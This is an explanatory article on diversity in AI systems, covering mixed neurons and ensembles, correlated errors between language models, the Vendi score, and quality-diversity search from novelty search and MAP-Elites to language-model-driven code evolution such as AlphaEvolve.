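# Diversity in AI systems: quality-diversity search, mixed components and models, and whether variety makes AI more capable or safer

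## What diversity means in AI, and what it would be for it to be an advantage in itself

Diversity in artificial intelligence (AI) means difference among things that do the same kind of work: the units inside one program, the candidate designs a search finds, the models that answer a question together, or the systems a whole society relies on. Many researchers hold that AI gets better or safer when these things differ. Analogies are part of the idea's appeal. In *Neuronal diversity can improve machine learning for physics and beyond*, Choudhary, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2022) compare mixed networks to mixed crops, which can be robust where a single crop is fragile. In *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) attribute the popularity of combined models partly to the comparison with a human committee, and warn that the comparison has limits.

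### Networks, models and ensembles

A neural network is a program built from layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results, applies a function called the activation function to the sum, and passes the output to the next layer. A training procedure sets the weights. It compares the network's outputs with the desired ones, expresses the gap as a single number called the loss, and nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the loss. It repeats this many times. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), the largest networks have trillions of weights, also called parameters.

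A network's architecture is its design, as opposed to its weights. It includes how many layers the network has, what kind of units it uses and how they are connected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) names the transformer architecture as the basis of most modern general-purpose models. Two networks with the same architecture can end up with quite different weights because training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples. Programmers control that chance with a number called the random seed.

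A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or word-fragment. Today's chat assistants are language models trained further to follow instructions. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare systems. An ensemble is several models plus a rule that combines their outputs into one answer, such as averaging numbers or taking a vote.

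### Four levels

Claims for diversity concern four different levels, and evidence from one does not carry over to the others without argument.

- Parts of one network. Most networks use the same activation function throughout a layer. Choudhary and colleagues let a network learn two kinds of neuron and mix them, and found that the mixture did better on average than either kind alone. This is component diversity.
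- Candidate solutions in a search. Quality-diversity search keeps an archive of many good solutions that differ in measured features of behaviour (behaviour descriptors), where ordinary optimisation keeps the single best.
- Models within one system. Ensembles belong here, and so do teams of language models that draft, criticise and merge answers. If the models differ in design, they have architecture diversity.
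- AI systems across society. If every employer screens applicants with the same model, an applicant whom that model misjudges has nowhere else to go. Researchers call this state monoculture.

The hoped-for benefit of diversity differs by level. A network or an ensemble combines its differing parts to make the output more accurate. In a search, the varied collection is itself the product. Across society, usually nobody combines the outputs. Employers, for example, don't pool their decisions, and the hope is only that their mistakes will affect different people.

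### Design, behaviour and error

AI systems can differ in design (architecture, training data, developer), in behaviour (what they output) or in error (which cases they get wrong). Researchers tend to have evidence about one of these but want to know about another. Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 300 papers on diversity for *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing*, and found enough inconsistency to ask that authors state why they want diversity, what they measure it on, where and how. "Diversity" can also mean the representation of social groups. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that such representation does not guarantee epistemic diversity, which concerns the knowledge a model passes on.

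Models with identical designs can behave differently. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), researchers trained the same architecture five times from the same starting weights, changing only how the training examples were grouped into batches. In one configuration, two of the five runs did substantially worse than the others on all three sets of unfamiliar test images, and in another configuration, one run did.

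Systems with different designs can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one leaderboard dataset, when two models both erred, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. A shared developer or architecture made agreement more likely, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even without either. In a small fact-checking experiment, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a judge from the Gemma family and the larger of two judges from the Qwen family erred more alike than the two Qwen judges did. The benefit of a second stage seemed to depend on how similar the errors were. Replacing a judge's verdicts with those of the second stage gained 10.0 points where the two erred least alike and 3.0 points where they erred most alike. With only six set-ups and two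 judges, the experiment is weak evidence against judging diversity by developer.

How similarly two systems behave also doesn't determine whether they make the same errors. Suppose two systems each answer 99 of 100 questions correctly but miss different ones. They agree on 98 questions, so their behaviour looks nearly identical, yet they share no errors. Conversely, two essays on a battle may have no sentence or argument in common and still give the same wrong date. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that models can reach similar answers by different processes, and different answers despite sharing processes, so comparing two models' answers on one task does not settle whether they will fail together on another.

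Models still have some error diversity. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) compared five models on 500 calculation problems. The correlations between their patterns of success and failure ran from about 0.38 to 0.65, where 1 would mean that two models succeed and fail on exactly the same problems. The patterns overlap a good deal but leave considerable room for one model to catch another's mistake.

### Counting distinct items: the Vendi score

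A general measure of diversity has to work on neurons, robot designs and paragraphs. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) adapts one from ecology, where the "effective number" of species corrects the raw count for how unevenly a population is divided among them. The adapted measure uses degrees of similarity between items instead of species.

The user first picks a similarity function, which gives 1 for an item compared with itself and, in the simplest case, 0 for two items with nothing in common. For n items this yields a table K with n rows and n columns. The next step is to divide every entry by n and compute the eigenvalues of the result, written λ₁ to λₙ. These are never negative and they add up to 1. (If the items fall into groups, identical within each group and wholly unlike across groups, the non-zero eigenvalues are simply the groups' shares of the total.) The score is the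 exponential of their entropy:

VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ), with 0 log 0 counted as 0.

For three answers to the same question it works out like this:

| Three answers | Eigenvalues | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Two identical, one wholly unlike | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 1.89 |
| Every pair half similar | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 2.38 |
| All wholly unlike | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3 |

The Vendi score has a more useful scale than the more common measure, average dissimilarity between pairs. As the number of equally common, wholly unlike kinds in a collection goes from two to four to eight, average dissimilarity rises only from 1/2 to 3/4 to 7/8, while the Vendi score rises from 2 to 4 to 8. The Vendi score also doesn't require researchers to choose a bin size, as they must in quality-diversity search when they count filled bins.

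The Vendi score measures differences in behaviour and ignores correctness, so three completely different wrong answers score a perfect 3. Friedman and Dieng themselves say that it should be used with a measure of quality. Its reliability also depends on the similarity function. For text, researchers usually compute similarity from embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 embedding-based diversity measures. They separated diversity into variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly the items are spread over them) and disparity (how far apart the categories are), and built series of collections in which only one of these changed at a time. No measure responded to only one component. On sentences from Wikipedia, the Vendi score's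 ranking of the collections had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true order, compared with 0.88 for the best measure, Graph Entropy. With an embedding that captures writing style instead of meaning, the measures could not detect diversity of meaning.

### Three readings of "an advantage in itself"

Someone who calls diversity intrinsically advantageous may mean any of three things.

Diversity has final value if it is worth having even when nothing else improves. Someone might value a variety of minds in this way, as others value a variety of species or languages. No accuracy score could confirm or refute this view. Diversity has general benefit if it always raises performance when the members' quality and the total computation are held equal. It has conditional benefit if it does so only under further conditions, such as the members being better than chance or somebody being able to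 tell which of them to trust.

The technical literature is about the benefits of diversity, even where the phrasing suggests that diversity is an advantage in itself. Choudhary and colleagues found that training reached a lower loss when neurons differed than when they were alike. This is a result about performance, though they write of systems that "spontaneously select diversity over uniformity". Wood and colleagues say more bluntly that nobody wants predictions to differ "just for the sake of it", at the expense of the result.

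Suppose three experts vote on yes-or-no questions, each is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right 97.2 per cent of the time. Adding a fourth member who guesses by flipping a coin, with ties also settled by a coin flip, makes the panel more diverse, since the guesser disagrees with each expert on half the questions while any two experts disagree on 18 per cent. But the panel's accuracy drops to 91.8 per cent, whereas a fourth expert like the first three would have left it at 97.2.

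In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) observed a milder version of the guesser. They had a language model merge 30 answers from one model to questions on a broad knowledge benchmark, then included answers from a second model. Accuracy rose by around 2 per cent when the second model was about as good as the first, but fell by more than 1.5 per cent when the second model scored 5 per cent lower on its own.

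The opposite case is adding an exact copy of the best expert. Two identical answers still have a Vendi score of 1, and the pair is right exactly as often as the expert alone but takes twice the compute. In a larger panel, a copy can change the result because it doubles one member's vote. If one expert is right 99 per cent of the time and two colleagues are right 70 per cent of the time, copying the best one raises the majority vote's accuracy from 90.6 to 94.8 per cent. The panel becomes more accurate and, if anything, less diverse. The gain comes from giving the best expert more weight, and using that expert alone would give 99 per cent.

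These cases refute the popular slogan that more diversity means better results, but they don't affect the final value reading. The guesser example doesn't refute general benefit either, because the guesser lowered the panel's average quality, and general benefit applies only to panels whose members are equally good. A different example does refute it. Suppose three voters are each right 40 per cent of the time, as might happen on trick questions. A panel of three copies of one such voter is also right 40 per cent of the time. A panel of three who err independently is more diverse, with members of the same quality and the same total computation, but it is right only 35.2 per cent of the time.

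So general benefit is false as a claim about every domain, but it can still hold throughout a particular one. Wood and colleagues recall that when a panel averages numerical predictions and is scored by squared error, its error equals the members' average error minus a measure of their disagreement. More disagreement therefore always helps if the average error stays the same. They find no such guarantee for right-or-wrong scoring. Most of the interesting debate is thus about conditional benefit, specifically what the conditions are and how often real systems meet them.

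### What a fair experiment holds equal

An experiment on diversity has to change how the members differ and as little else as possible, but at least four other things tend to change too.

The guesser shows why the members' quality matters when comparing panels. Two panels can have the same average quality but very different best members, so a careful experimenter reports both the average and the best. Li and colleagues found that on two of their three benchmarks, measures that gave stronger members more weight accounted for the combined result better than the plain average did. Quality also limits how much diversity is possible. Two systems that are each right 99 per cent of the time can disagree on at most 2 per cent of yes-or-no questions, so a less accurate panel can easily look more diverse.

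Asking six models of similar size once each takes about six times as much computation as asking one of them once, so the fair comparison is with one model asked six times. Li and colleagues made that comparison, with six outputs on each side, although six outputs from models of unequal size do not take the same amount of computation. Their test of a second model was less well controlled, because they added its answers to the 30 already merged.

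The number of parameters raises the same problem for trained networks. Five networks with a million weights each have five million in total, so comparing them with a single network of a million weights proves little. They should be compared with one network of five million weights and also with five separately trained networks of a single design. Networks of one design can still differ greatly after separate training, so the second comparison isolates what the difference in design adds.

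Tuning effort is the easiest of the four to overlook. Engineers try many settings before they report a result, and the method that gets more tries is more likely to win. Choudhary and colleagues add an outer loop to ordinary network training to learn the neuron types, which they acknowledge takes significant computation. A fair comparison would give a uniform network the same amount of computation to find its single best activation function.

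Even with all four equal, one run of each design is not enough to show which is better. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) trained one image-recognition design with 10,000 random seeds, and accuracy ranged from 89.01 to 90.83 per cent, a gap that many in the field would accept as a publishable advance. The higher-scoring runs are not really better, either. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) divided the test images in two and found that, after long training, networks that did well on one half did almost no better than the rest on the other. A mixed design that beats a uniform one by a point in a single comparison may therefore have done so by luck. Choudhary and colleagues trained their networks from 50 or 100 random starts and compared the whole distributions, which is roughly what a claim of this size needs.

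## Quality-diversity search: collecting many good and different solutions

An ordinary optimiser scores each candidate by how well it does the job and builds on the best. Quality-diversity search grew out of cases where this works badly. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) described novelty search, which ignores how well candidates do the job and rewards them only for behaving differently from earlier ones. In one maze, novelty search reached the goal in 39 of 40 runs, while a search that rewarded getting closer to the goal reached it in three.

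### Deceptive objectives

An objective is deceptive if rewarding progress towards it leads the search away from it. Lehman and Stanley give the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens around your fingers when you pull them apart. To get out, you first have to push your fingers further in, which looks like a step backwards. On such problems, an optimiser tends to get stuck at a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves even though better ones exist.

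In the maze experiment, a simulated robot had a fixed time to get from a start to a goal. A small neural network steered it, using six sensors for the distance to the nearest wall and four for the direction of the goal. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT produced the networks. NEAT keeps a population of networks (250 here) and repeatedly makes randomly altered copies of those with the highest scores. It starts with very small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections.

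Lehman and Stanley ran NEAT with three kinds of score. One was how close to the goal the robot ended up. In the hard maze this is deceptive, because dead ends lead towards the goal and the real route passes through places that score much lower. Another was a random number. The last was novelty, with the robot's final position x as its behaviour descriptor:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), summed over i = 1 to k

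Here μ₁ to μₖ are the k final positions nearest to the robot's own, taken from the current population and a permanent list of robots that were highly novel when they first appeared. A robot scores higher the farther it stops from these positions. The program uses the goal only to end the search when a robot reaches it.

| Score | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
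| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

(A later passage of the paper reports four successes, not three, for the closeness score in the hard maze.) Each run could evaluate up to 250,000 robots, and NEAT had the same settings throughout, so the difference comes from the score alone. Both methods always succeeded in the medium maze, but novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average, compared with about 56,000 for the closeness score.

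### From novelty to an archive of elites

Novelty search does not reward improving a solution once it has found one. Performance can be rewarded as well, but if every candidate competes with every other on, say, speed, the naturally fast kinds crowd out the rest. Lehman and Stanley's next algorithm, novelty search with local competition, therefore gives each candidate two scores, one for its distance in behaviour from its 15 nearest neighbours and one for its performance relative to those neighbours. This lets a creature of a slow kind survive if it is fast compared with others of that kind.

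Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, replaced the shifting neighbourhoods with fixed cells. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, works as follows.

1. The designer chooses a measure of performance and a few behaviour descriptors. For robot bodies these might be speed, and then height and weight.
2. The designer divides the range of each descriptor into intervals. Every combination of intervals is one cell of the archive, such as "tall and light".
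3. The program generates some random solutions, evaluates them and puts each in its cell, keeping only the best where several fall in the same one.
4. It picks a filled cell at random and copies the solution there, called the elite.
5. It alters the copy at random. (Some newer versions have a language model propose the change.)
6. It evaluates the altered copy, recording both its performance and its descriptors.
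7. It stores the copy if the matching cell is empty or holds something worse, and otherwise throws it away. Then it returns to step 4.

The child may land in a different cell from its parent, and nobody can tell in advance which one. Many different blueprints give a robot of the same height and weight, so the only way to find out what is possible in a cell is to try blueprints.

Researchers usually report two measures of the archive as a whole. Coverage is the number of filled cells, often given as a share of all cells or of those that it is possible to fill. The QD-score is the sum of the performance values of all stored solutions. Suppose an archive has four cells holding solutions worth 3, 5, nothing and 2. Its coverage is 3/4 and its QD-score is 10. What a new child worth 4 does to these numbers depends on where it lands:

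| Child lands in | What happens | Coverage | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The empty cell | It enters | 4/4 | 14 |
| The cell holding 3 | It replaces the occupant | 3/4 | 11 |
| The cell holding 2 | It replaces the occupant | 3/4 | 12 |
| The cell holding 5 | The program rejects it | 3/4 | 10 |

By an ordinary optimiser's measure, no row shows progress, since the best solution is still worth 5. But an archive with four mediocre solutions can have a higher QD-score than one with a single excellent solution, and a designer who divides the space more finely can raise the score without finding anything better. The score also makes sense only if performance values are never negative.

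Cully and Demiris (2017), in *Quality and Diversity Optimization*, showed that MAP-Elites and novelty search with local competition are variants of one general scheme. Both differ from the older practice of searching for all the local optima of a function. *Procedural Content Generation through Quality Diversity* (2019) points out that solutions at different local optima may all behave the same way.

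An archive of different behaviours can still contain similar designs. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Mouret, 2018) argues that high-performing solutions have a lot in common even when they behave differently, so they probably occupy a small part of the space of possible designs. A well-filled archive is therefore evidence only of varied behaviour.

### Variety as the product: a robot that loses a leg

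One use of a varied archive is to provide backups when a solution stops working. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) built an archive of gaits for a six-legged robot, each defined by 36 numbers. The descriptors were the shares of time that each leg spends on the ground, with five levels per leg, which makes 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. MAP-Elites ran 40 million evaluations on a simulation of the undamaged robot and filled about 13,000 cells, which took about two weeks on one computer.

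The damaged robot looks for a gait that works without diagnosing the damage. It tries the gait with the highest predicted speed for a few seconds and measures the real speed. A statistical model (a Gaussian process) then corrects the prediction for that gait and, to a lesser extent, for gaits with similar descriptors. If a gait that relies on the missing leg fails, the predicted speeds of similar gaits drop too, and the next trial comes from a different part of the archive. The robot stops when a gait reaches at least 90 per cent of the highest speed still predicted for any gait.

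Cully and colleagues compared the resulting gaits with a standard hand-designed one. On the undamaged robot, the resulting gaits had a median speed of 0.32 metres per second, compared with 0.24 for the standard gait. The researchers then tested the robot with one leg shortened, one leg unpowered, one leg missing, and two legs missing. The standard gait slowed to between 0.03 and 0.05 metres per second, while the robot with the archive found gaits with median speeds from 0.17 to 0.24, typically in about a minute and eight trials.

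It is harder to say how much of this comes from variety. In simulated tests with one leg missing, the full method reached 0.26 metres per second after 17 trials. Picking gaits from the archive at random reached 0.21, and a standard optimiser working directly on the 36 numbers reached only 0.04. But that optimiser did not have the benefit of 40 million simulated evaluations. A fairer comparison would have used the same computation to find the fastest gait and thousands of close variations on it.

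Random sampling also produced quite diverse gaits, but they were much slower than those found by MAP-Elites. With 20 million evaluations each, random sampling filled 55 per cent of the cells and MAP-Elites filled 83 per cent. The random gaits averaged 0.06 metres per second, while those in the MAP-Elites archive averaged 0.22.

### Variety as a means: stepping stones

Collecting many solutions can be useful even to someone who wants only one, because some may be stepping stones, intermediate solutions from which the search can reach a better one. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019), which describes a system that invents new training environments along with agents to solve them, notes that stepping stones need not look more and more like the final solution and are not known in advance. An archive keeps the best solution of each kind, even if it looks poor overall, and a later mutation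 of that solution may be the best of another kind.

Mouret and Clune found signs of this when they traced the ancestry of individual elites. Most elites had a parent with similar descriptors, but over many generations the lineages had moved across large parts of the archive.

Their comparisons with other optimisers at equal numbers of evaluations had mixed results. On one task, small networks had to report whether both halves of an eight-pixel image contained an object. MAP-Elites, with connection cost and modularity as descriptors, beat an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, novelty search with local competition and random sampling over 20 runs each. It had higher coverage, and its best network also performed better, even though the ordinary algorithm was designed only to find the best network.

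On the other task, designing soft robots that move quickly, MAP-Elites again filled far more cells, but its best robot was not significantly faster than those of two rivals. It scored lower than they did on precision, Mouret and Clune's measure of how close a run's solutions come to the best known solutions for the cells it filled. The rivals had concentrated on a few cells, while MAP-Elites had spread the same effort over thousands. With only five to eight finished runs per method, the lack of a significant difference between the best robots is weak evidence either way. Mouret and Clune call all their data preliminary and caution against firm conclusions. *MAP-Elites enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics* (2020) prefers the QD-score to precision for such comparisons, because precision falls whenever an algorithm adds a weak solution in a new cell. This reason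 applies only when the goal is a good collection rather than a single best robot.

Mouret and Clune did not test MAP-Elites against CMA-ES, which *Multi-Objective Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2025) describes as among the most competitive methods for optimising a single objective when only the candidates' scores are available. Its win over their ordinary evolutionary algorithm therefore does not show that MAP-Elites beats the best single-objective methods.

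*Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (Qian, Xue and Wang, 2024) provides the most closely controlled comparison, though it is theoretical. It compares MAP-Elites with an ordinary evolutionary algorithm whose population is as large as the MAP-Elites archive. The only difference is that in MAP-Elites a new solution competes only with the occupant of its cell, while in the ordinary algorithm it competes with the worst member of the whole population.

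One of the two problems is to choose at most k items, such as locations for sensors, so that the set is as valuable as possible. Adding an item never lowers the set's value, but it adds less the more items the set already has. With the number of items as the descriptor, MAP-Elites finds a set worth at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible value in an expected time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. On some instances, the ordinary algorithm needs exponential time to get past about half of the best value. The MAP-Elites archive has a place for the best set of each size, so the search can build up a good large set one item at a time. In the ordinary algorithm, larger and more valuable sets can push out the small ones, and the survivors may need several simultaneous swaps to improve.

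This proves that keeping variety can help when the number of evaluations is the same, but not that it usually does, since the instances where the ordinary algorithm fails may be rare. The number of items also suits this problem very well as a descriptor.

The best-known success of the stepping-stone idea is in video games. In *Montezuma's Revenge* the player must climb ladders, jump across platforms and avoid an enemy before scoring any points. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that DQN, a standard learning algorithm, still scored 0 after 200 million frames of play. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) applied Go-Explore to the game. Go-Explore keeps an archive of situations reached in the game, grouping similar screens into cells and storing the best route found to each cell. It then picks a cell, returns to it and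 explores from there with random actions. In a later phase it trains a network on the best routes so that the network can play under less predictable conditions.

Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier algorithm and 4,753 for an average human. On *Pitfall*, where earlier algorithms had scored nothing under the same rules, it averaged 6,954. These large gains may not come from variety alone, because Go-Explore could also return to a cell instantly by restoring a saved state of the game, whereas other learning algorithms have to play their way back.

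An experiment with a simulated robot arm helps separate the two. The arm was rewarded only for putting an object on a given shelf. Ecoffet and colleagues tested another algorithm that used the same cells as Go-Explore and got a bonus for reaching rarely visited ones. After a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore's exploration phase used, it had never earned the reward and had reached only a fraction of the cells. So rewarding novelty was not enough here, and the algorithm also had to store the different situations and return to them.

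### The argument against objectives

In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) draw a much broader lesson from novelty search, suggesting that the habit of searching for a fixed objective may ultimately limit what anyone can achieve. Some of the argument's premises have better evidence than others.

It begins with the claim that hard goals have prerequisites. No small random change turns a network that falls over into one that walks, so the search has to pass through something in between. I doubt that

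 anyone would dispute this.

The next premise is that intermediate solutions often score badly on the goal. A walking robot needs legs that swing back and forth, but the first networks to produce a swing make the robot fall, and a score for distance walked gives them no credit. The hard maze supports this premise, since rewarding closeness to the goal did no better there than selecting at random. The medium maze shows that the premise doesn't always hold, because rewarding closeness succeeded there in all 40 runs and random selection in only 21.

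Lehman and Stanley then claim that the problem grows with ambition. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* says that "the more ambitious the objective is, the less informative the gradient" that leads to it. Their argument depends mostly on this premise, which has the least support. When they moved from mazes to the harder task of two-legged walking, novelty search still beat objective-based search, averaging 4.04 metres against 2.88 over 50 runs, but by a much smaller margin than in the hard maze. *NOVELEAT*, a student paper, reports at second hand that Stanley and a colleague took images that people had bred on the website Picbreeder and could not breed them again to the same standard when the image itself was the objective. Even if that is right, the people on the website chose images by taste, so the result is stronger evidence against one kind of objective than it is for novelty.

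The last premise is that rewarding novelty preserves the stepping stones, because a search that promotes everything new also promotes them. This works only if there are few enough ways of being new. Lehman and Stanley defend this premise by arguing that walls and physics limit what a robot can do, that many networks produce the same behaviour, and that NEAT tries simple networks before complicated ones. Their own test shows that the walls matter a great deal. When they opened the outside of the hard maze, robots could keep being novel by wandering off in new directions, and novelty search succeeded in only five runs of 100, compared with two for rewarding closeness to the goal. They say it would be a mistake to conclude from their results that novelty search is "better".

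These premises are compatible with using objectives, as long as there are several. *Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity Maintenance?* (2023) proposes splitting a deceptive maze task into four measured features and treating each as an objective. Lexicase selection then chooses parents by going through the objectives in random order and keeping only the best candidates on each. Because the order changes, specialists in different features survive, and the population stays varied without any reward for variety. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) extends the idea to objectives built from other rules of thumb. If this works widely, deceptive problems are a reason to avoid relying on a single objective, and rewarding diversity is only one way to do that.

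### Whether descriptors bring the objective back in

A sceptic may suspect that the designer reintroduces the objective through the choice of descriptors. In the maze experiment, novelty search measured novelty by the robot's final position, and the task was to reach a particular position. Lehman and Stanley admit that the measure of novelty has to fit the domain.

There is good evidence that a designer's knowledge matters when choosing descriptors. When Ecoffet and colleagues defined Go-Explore's cells by the room, the character's position, the level and the keys it held, instead of by coarse pictures of the screen, the average score on *Montezuma's Revenge* rose from 43,791 to 1,731,645. Some of that gain came from better choices of which cell to return to, which the designers' cells also made possible. An earlier version, in *Go-Explore* (2019), had shown a similar jump, from 43,763 to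 666,474. Descriptors that leave out something important can hurt performance. Cully and colleagues also tested a robotic arm with 14 kinds of damage. It reached its target in every run for 12 of them, but in only 60 and 80 per cent of runs for the other two. The archive lacked the movements it needed in those two cases, which Cully and colleagues attributed mainly to a descriptor that recorded only the final position of the arm's tip.

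But a descriptor contains less information than an objective. Using final position as the descriptor specifies that location matters, but not which location is good. To test the effect of this difference, Lehman and Stanley used closeness to the goal as the descriptor and rewarded robots for being unusually close or unusually far. The search used the same measurement as the ordinary objective, but without treating closer as better. It solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs, significantly more than with the objective but far fewer than the 39 with final position. Dropping the direction therefore helped, but much less than choosing a good descriptor.

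Descriptors also don't always need to be chosen carefully. Lehman and Stanley recorded the robot's position 200 times during each run instead of once, and novelty search still solved the hard maze about as fast. For the six-legged robot, Cully and colleagues drew six descriptors at random from a list of 63, and the median speed after 17 simulated trials was 0.232 metres per second, compared with 0.241 for the original choice. However, all 63 were sensible measurements of how a robot walks.

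A more thorough approach is to let a program learn the descriptors, for example by training a network to compress recordings of behaviour into a few numbers. Go-Explore does something similar but simpler. It shrinks each frame of the game to a coarse picture and adjusts the coarseness automatically, with no knowledge of the particular game. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, this was enough to reach about nine times the average human score. These methods reduce the designer's influence but don't remove it, because somebody still decides what to record and how to compress it. Compression also keeps whatever varies a lot in the recordings, which may not be what matters for the task.

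### Whether the agenda gives diversity final value

Quality-diversity researchers sometimes write as if diversity were good in itself. *Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity Maintenance?* describes quality-diversity search as maintaining diversity "as an objective in-and-of itself". This accurately describes how the algorithms work. MAP-Elites stores a weak solution in an empty cell whether or not it ever leads to a good one, and novelty search rewards solutions only for being different.

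An algorithm's target is not necessarily what its designers value, though. A teacher may mark pupils on their spelling because she wants people to be able to read what they write. Researchers defend quality-diversity search by pointing to practical benefits: robots that walk after an injury, games that other programs could not play, and better optima. Mouret and Clune come closest to a different view when they remark that maps of how performance varies with behaviour are interesting in their own right. But there they value knowledge of the whole range of possibilities, and a varied archive is the way to get it.

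Lehman and Stanley consider what would happen if novelty search kept running after it had solved the maze. The search could continue indefinitely, producing ever more complex networks whose robots stop at slightly different points. Lehman and Stanley expect that a human observer would find this underwhelming. Anyone who valued variety of behaviour for its own sake would have to count each new stopping point as a small gain.

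## Quality-diversity search with language models

Randomly changing the 36 numbers that define a robot's gait may well improve it, but random changes usually break a computer program. A language model trained on a lot of code can propose sensible changes, so quality-diversity search can now work on programs and ordinary text. It also needs fewer tries. The six-legged robot's archive took 40 million evaluations, whereas Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that thousands of proposals are enough for their system, though on very different tasks.

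The drawback is that language models repeat themselves. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation*, note that a model asked for many programs tends to write similar ones, and that its stories converge on predictable patterns. An archive might help, because the search can show the model a different earlier solution each time. But this makes the prompts longer, so each proposal takes more compute, which matters a lot when comparing methods.

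### AlphaEvolve and its successors

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, works on problems where a computer can score a proposed answer automatically.

1. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version of it.
2. The system draws a parent program from its database, along with several other programs as inspiration.
3. It puts these into a prompt with instructions and, usually, their scores.
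4. A language model proposes edits to the parent.
5. The system applies the edits, runs the new program and scores it.
6. It stores promising programs in the database and returns to step 2.

AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction on about 75 per cent of a set of more than 50 open mathematical problems and beat it on about 20 per cent. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. Novikov and colleagues used two Gemini models, a fast one to generate many ideas and a stronger one to generate occasional better ones. They said they combined the models to balance speed and quality.

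In *MadEvolve*, Li, Zang and Münchmeyer (2026) describe quality-diversity methods such as MAP-Elites as a core component of AlphaEvolve. Their own system improves algorithms for cosmology. Each of its prompts contains the best program so far, some recent good ones, and some structurally different ones from a MAP-Elites grid.

None of this shows whether the variety helps. Testing that requires ablations, which are experiments that remove or replace one component at a time. Novikov and colleagues found in their ablations that AlphaEvolve does better with a better language model, but this concerns the quality of the proposals, not the variety of the database. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system of the same kind and reports more relevant ablations. When the task was to pack 26 circles into a square, a plain evolutionary version needed more than twice as many evaluations to match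 the full system. With 32 circles, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's result. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the archive, because the full system differs from the plain one in several ways, but *CodeEvolve* reports from further ablations that MAP-Elites was one of the key factors in beating AlphaEvolve.

The later systems use variety in different ways. ShinkaEvolve tries to use fewer proposals. According to Li, Zang and Münchmeyer, it rejects new programs that are too similar to earlier ones and learns during the run which of several language models to use. The Darwin Gödel Machine searches for improvements to the agent that runs the search, and according to Ishida, Makino and Sugiura (2026), in *QD-Rec*, the improved agent carries out the next round of improvement. Digital Red Queen makes programs compete against each other, and the strongest program of each round becomes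 an opponent in later rounds, so the standard keeps rising.

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of four evolutionary coding systems, including ShinkaEvolve and an open-source counterpart of AlphaEvolve. The most common kind of edit only tuned numbers in the program. About 30 per cent of the lines that the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier. Each run had 100 iterations, but the best program was typically only six steps from the starting program on mathematical tasks and four on programming contests. Most iterations therefore went to branches that contributed nothing to the best program.

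This differs from MAP-Elites on robots and small networks, where the ancestors of good solutions travelled across large parts of the archive. Short lineages leave little room for long chains of stepping stones. But they may understate the archive's contribution, since a lineage records a program's parent and not the other programs in the prompt.

### When a language model is also the judge

Nobody has a formula for the quality of a story or for how much two stories differ. One solution is to have a language model judge. Guo and colleagues describe an earlier system, Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback, in which models both write and evaluate the stories. Their own system measures difference partly with embeddings and partly with features such as sentiment and readability. They report 46.4 per cent higher coverage than the earlier system over 30 runs. They also report that their archives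 of programs led to tests that caught 34 per cent more edge cases.

Ishida and colleagues use a model as a judge to decide what enters the archive. Their system recommends items, such as companies to buy or papers to read, each with a written reason. The judge compares every new recommendation with its three nearest neighbours in the archive. If the judge finds the recommendation novel, the system adds it immediately. Otherwise, the recommendation must beat its nearest neighbour in a blind comparison. The judge comes from a different model family than the model that writes the recommendations, to reduce the risk that a model favours its own writing.

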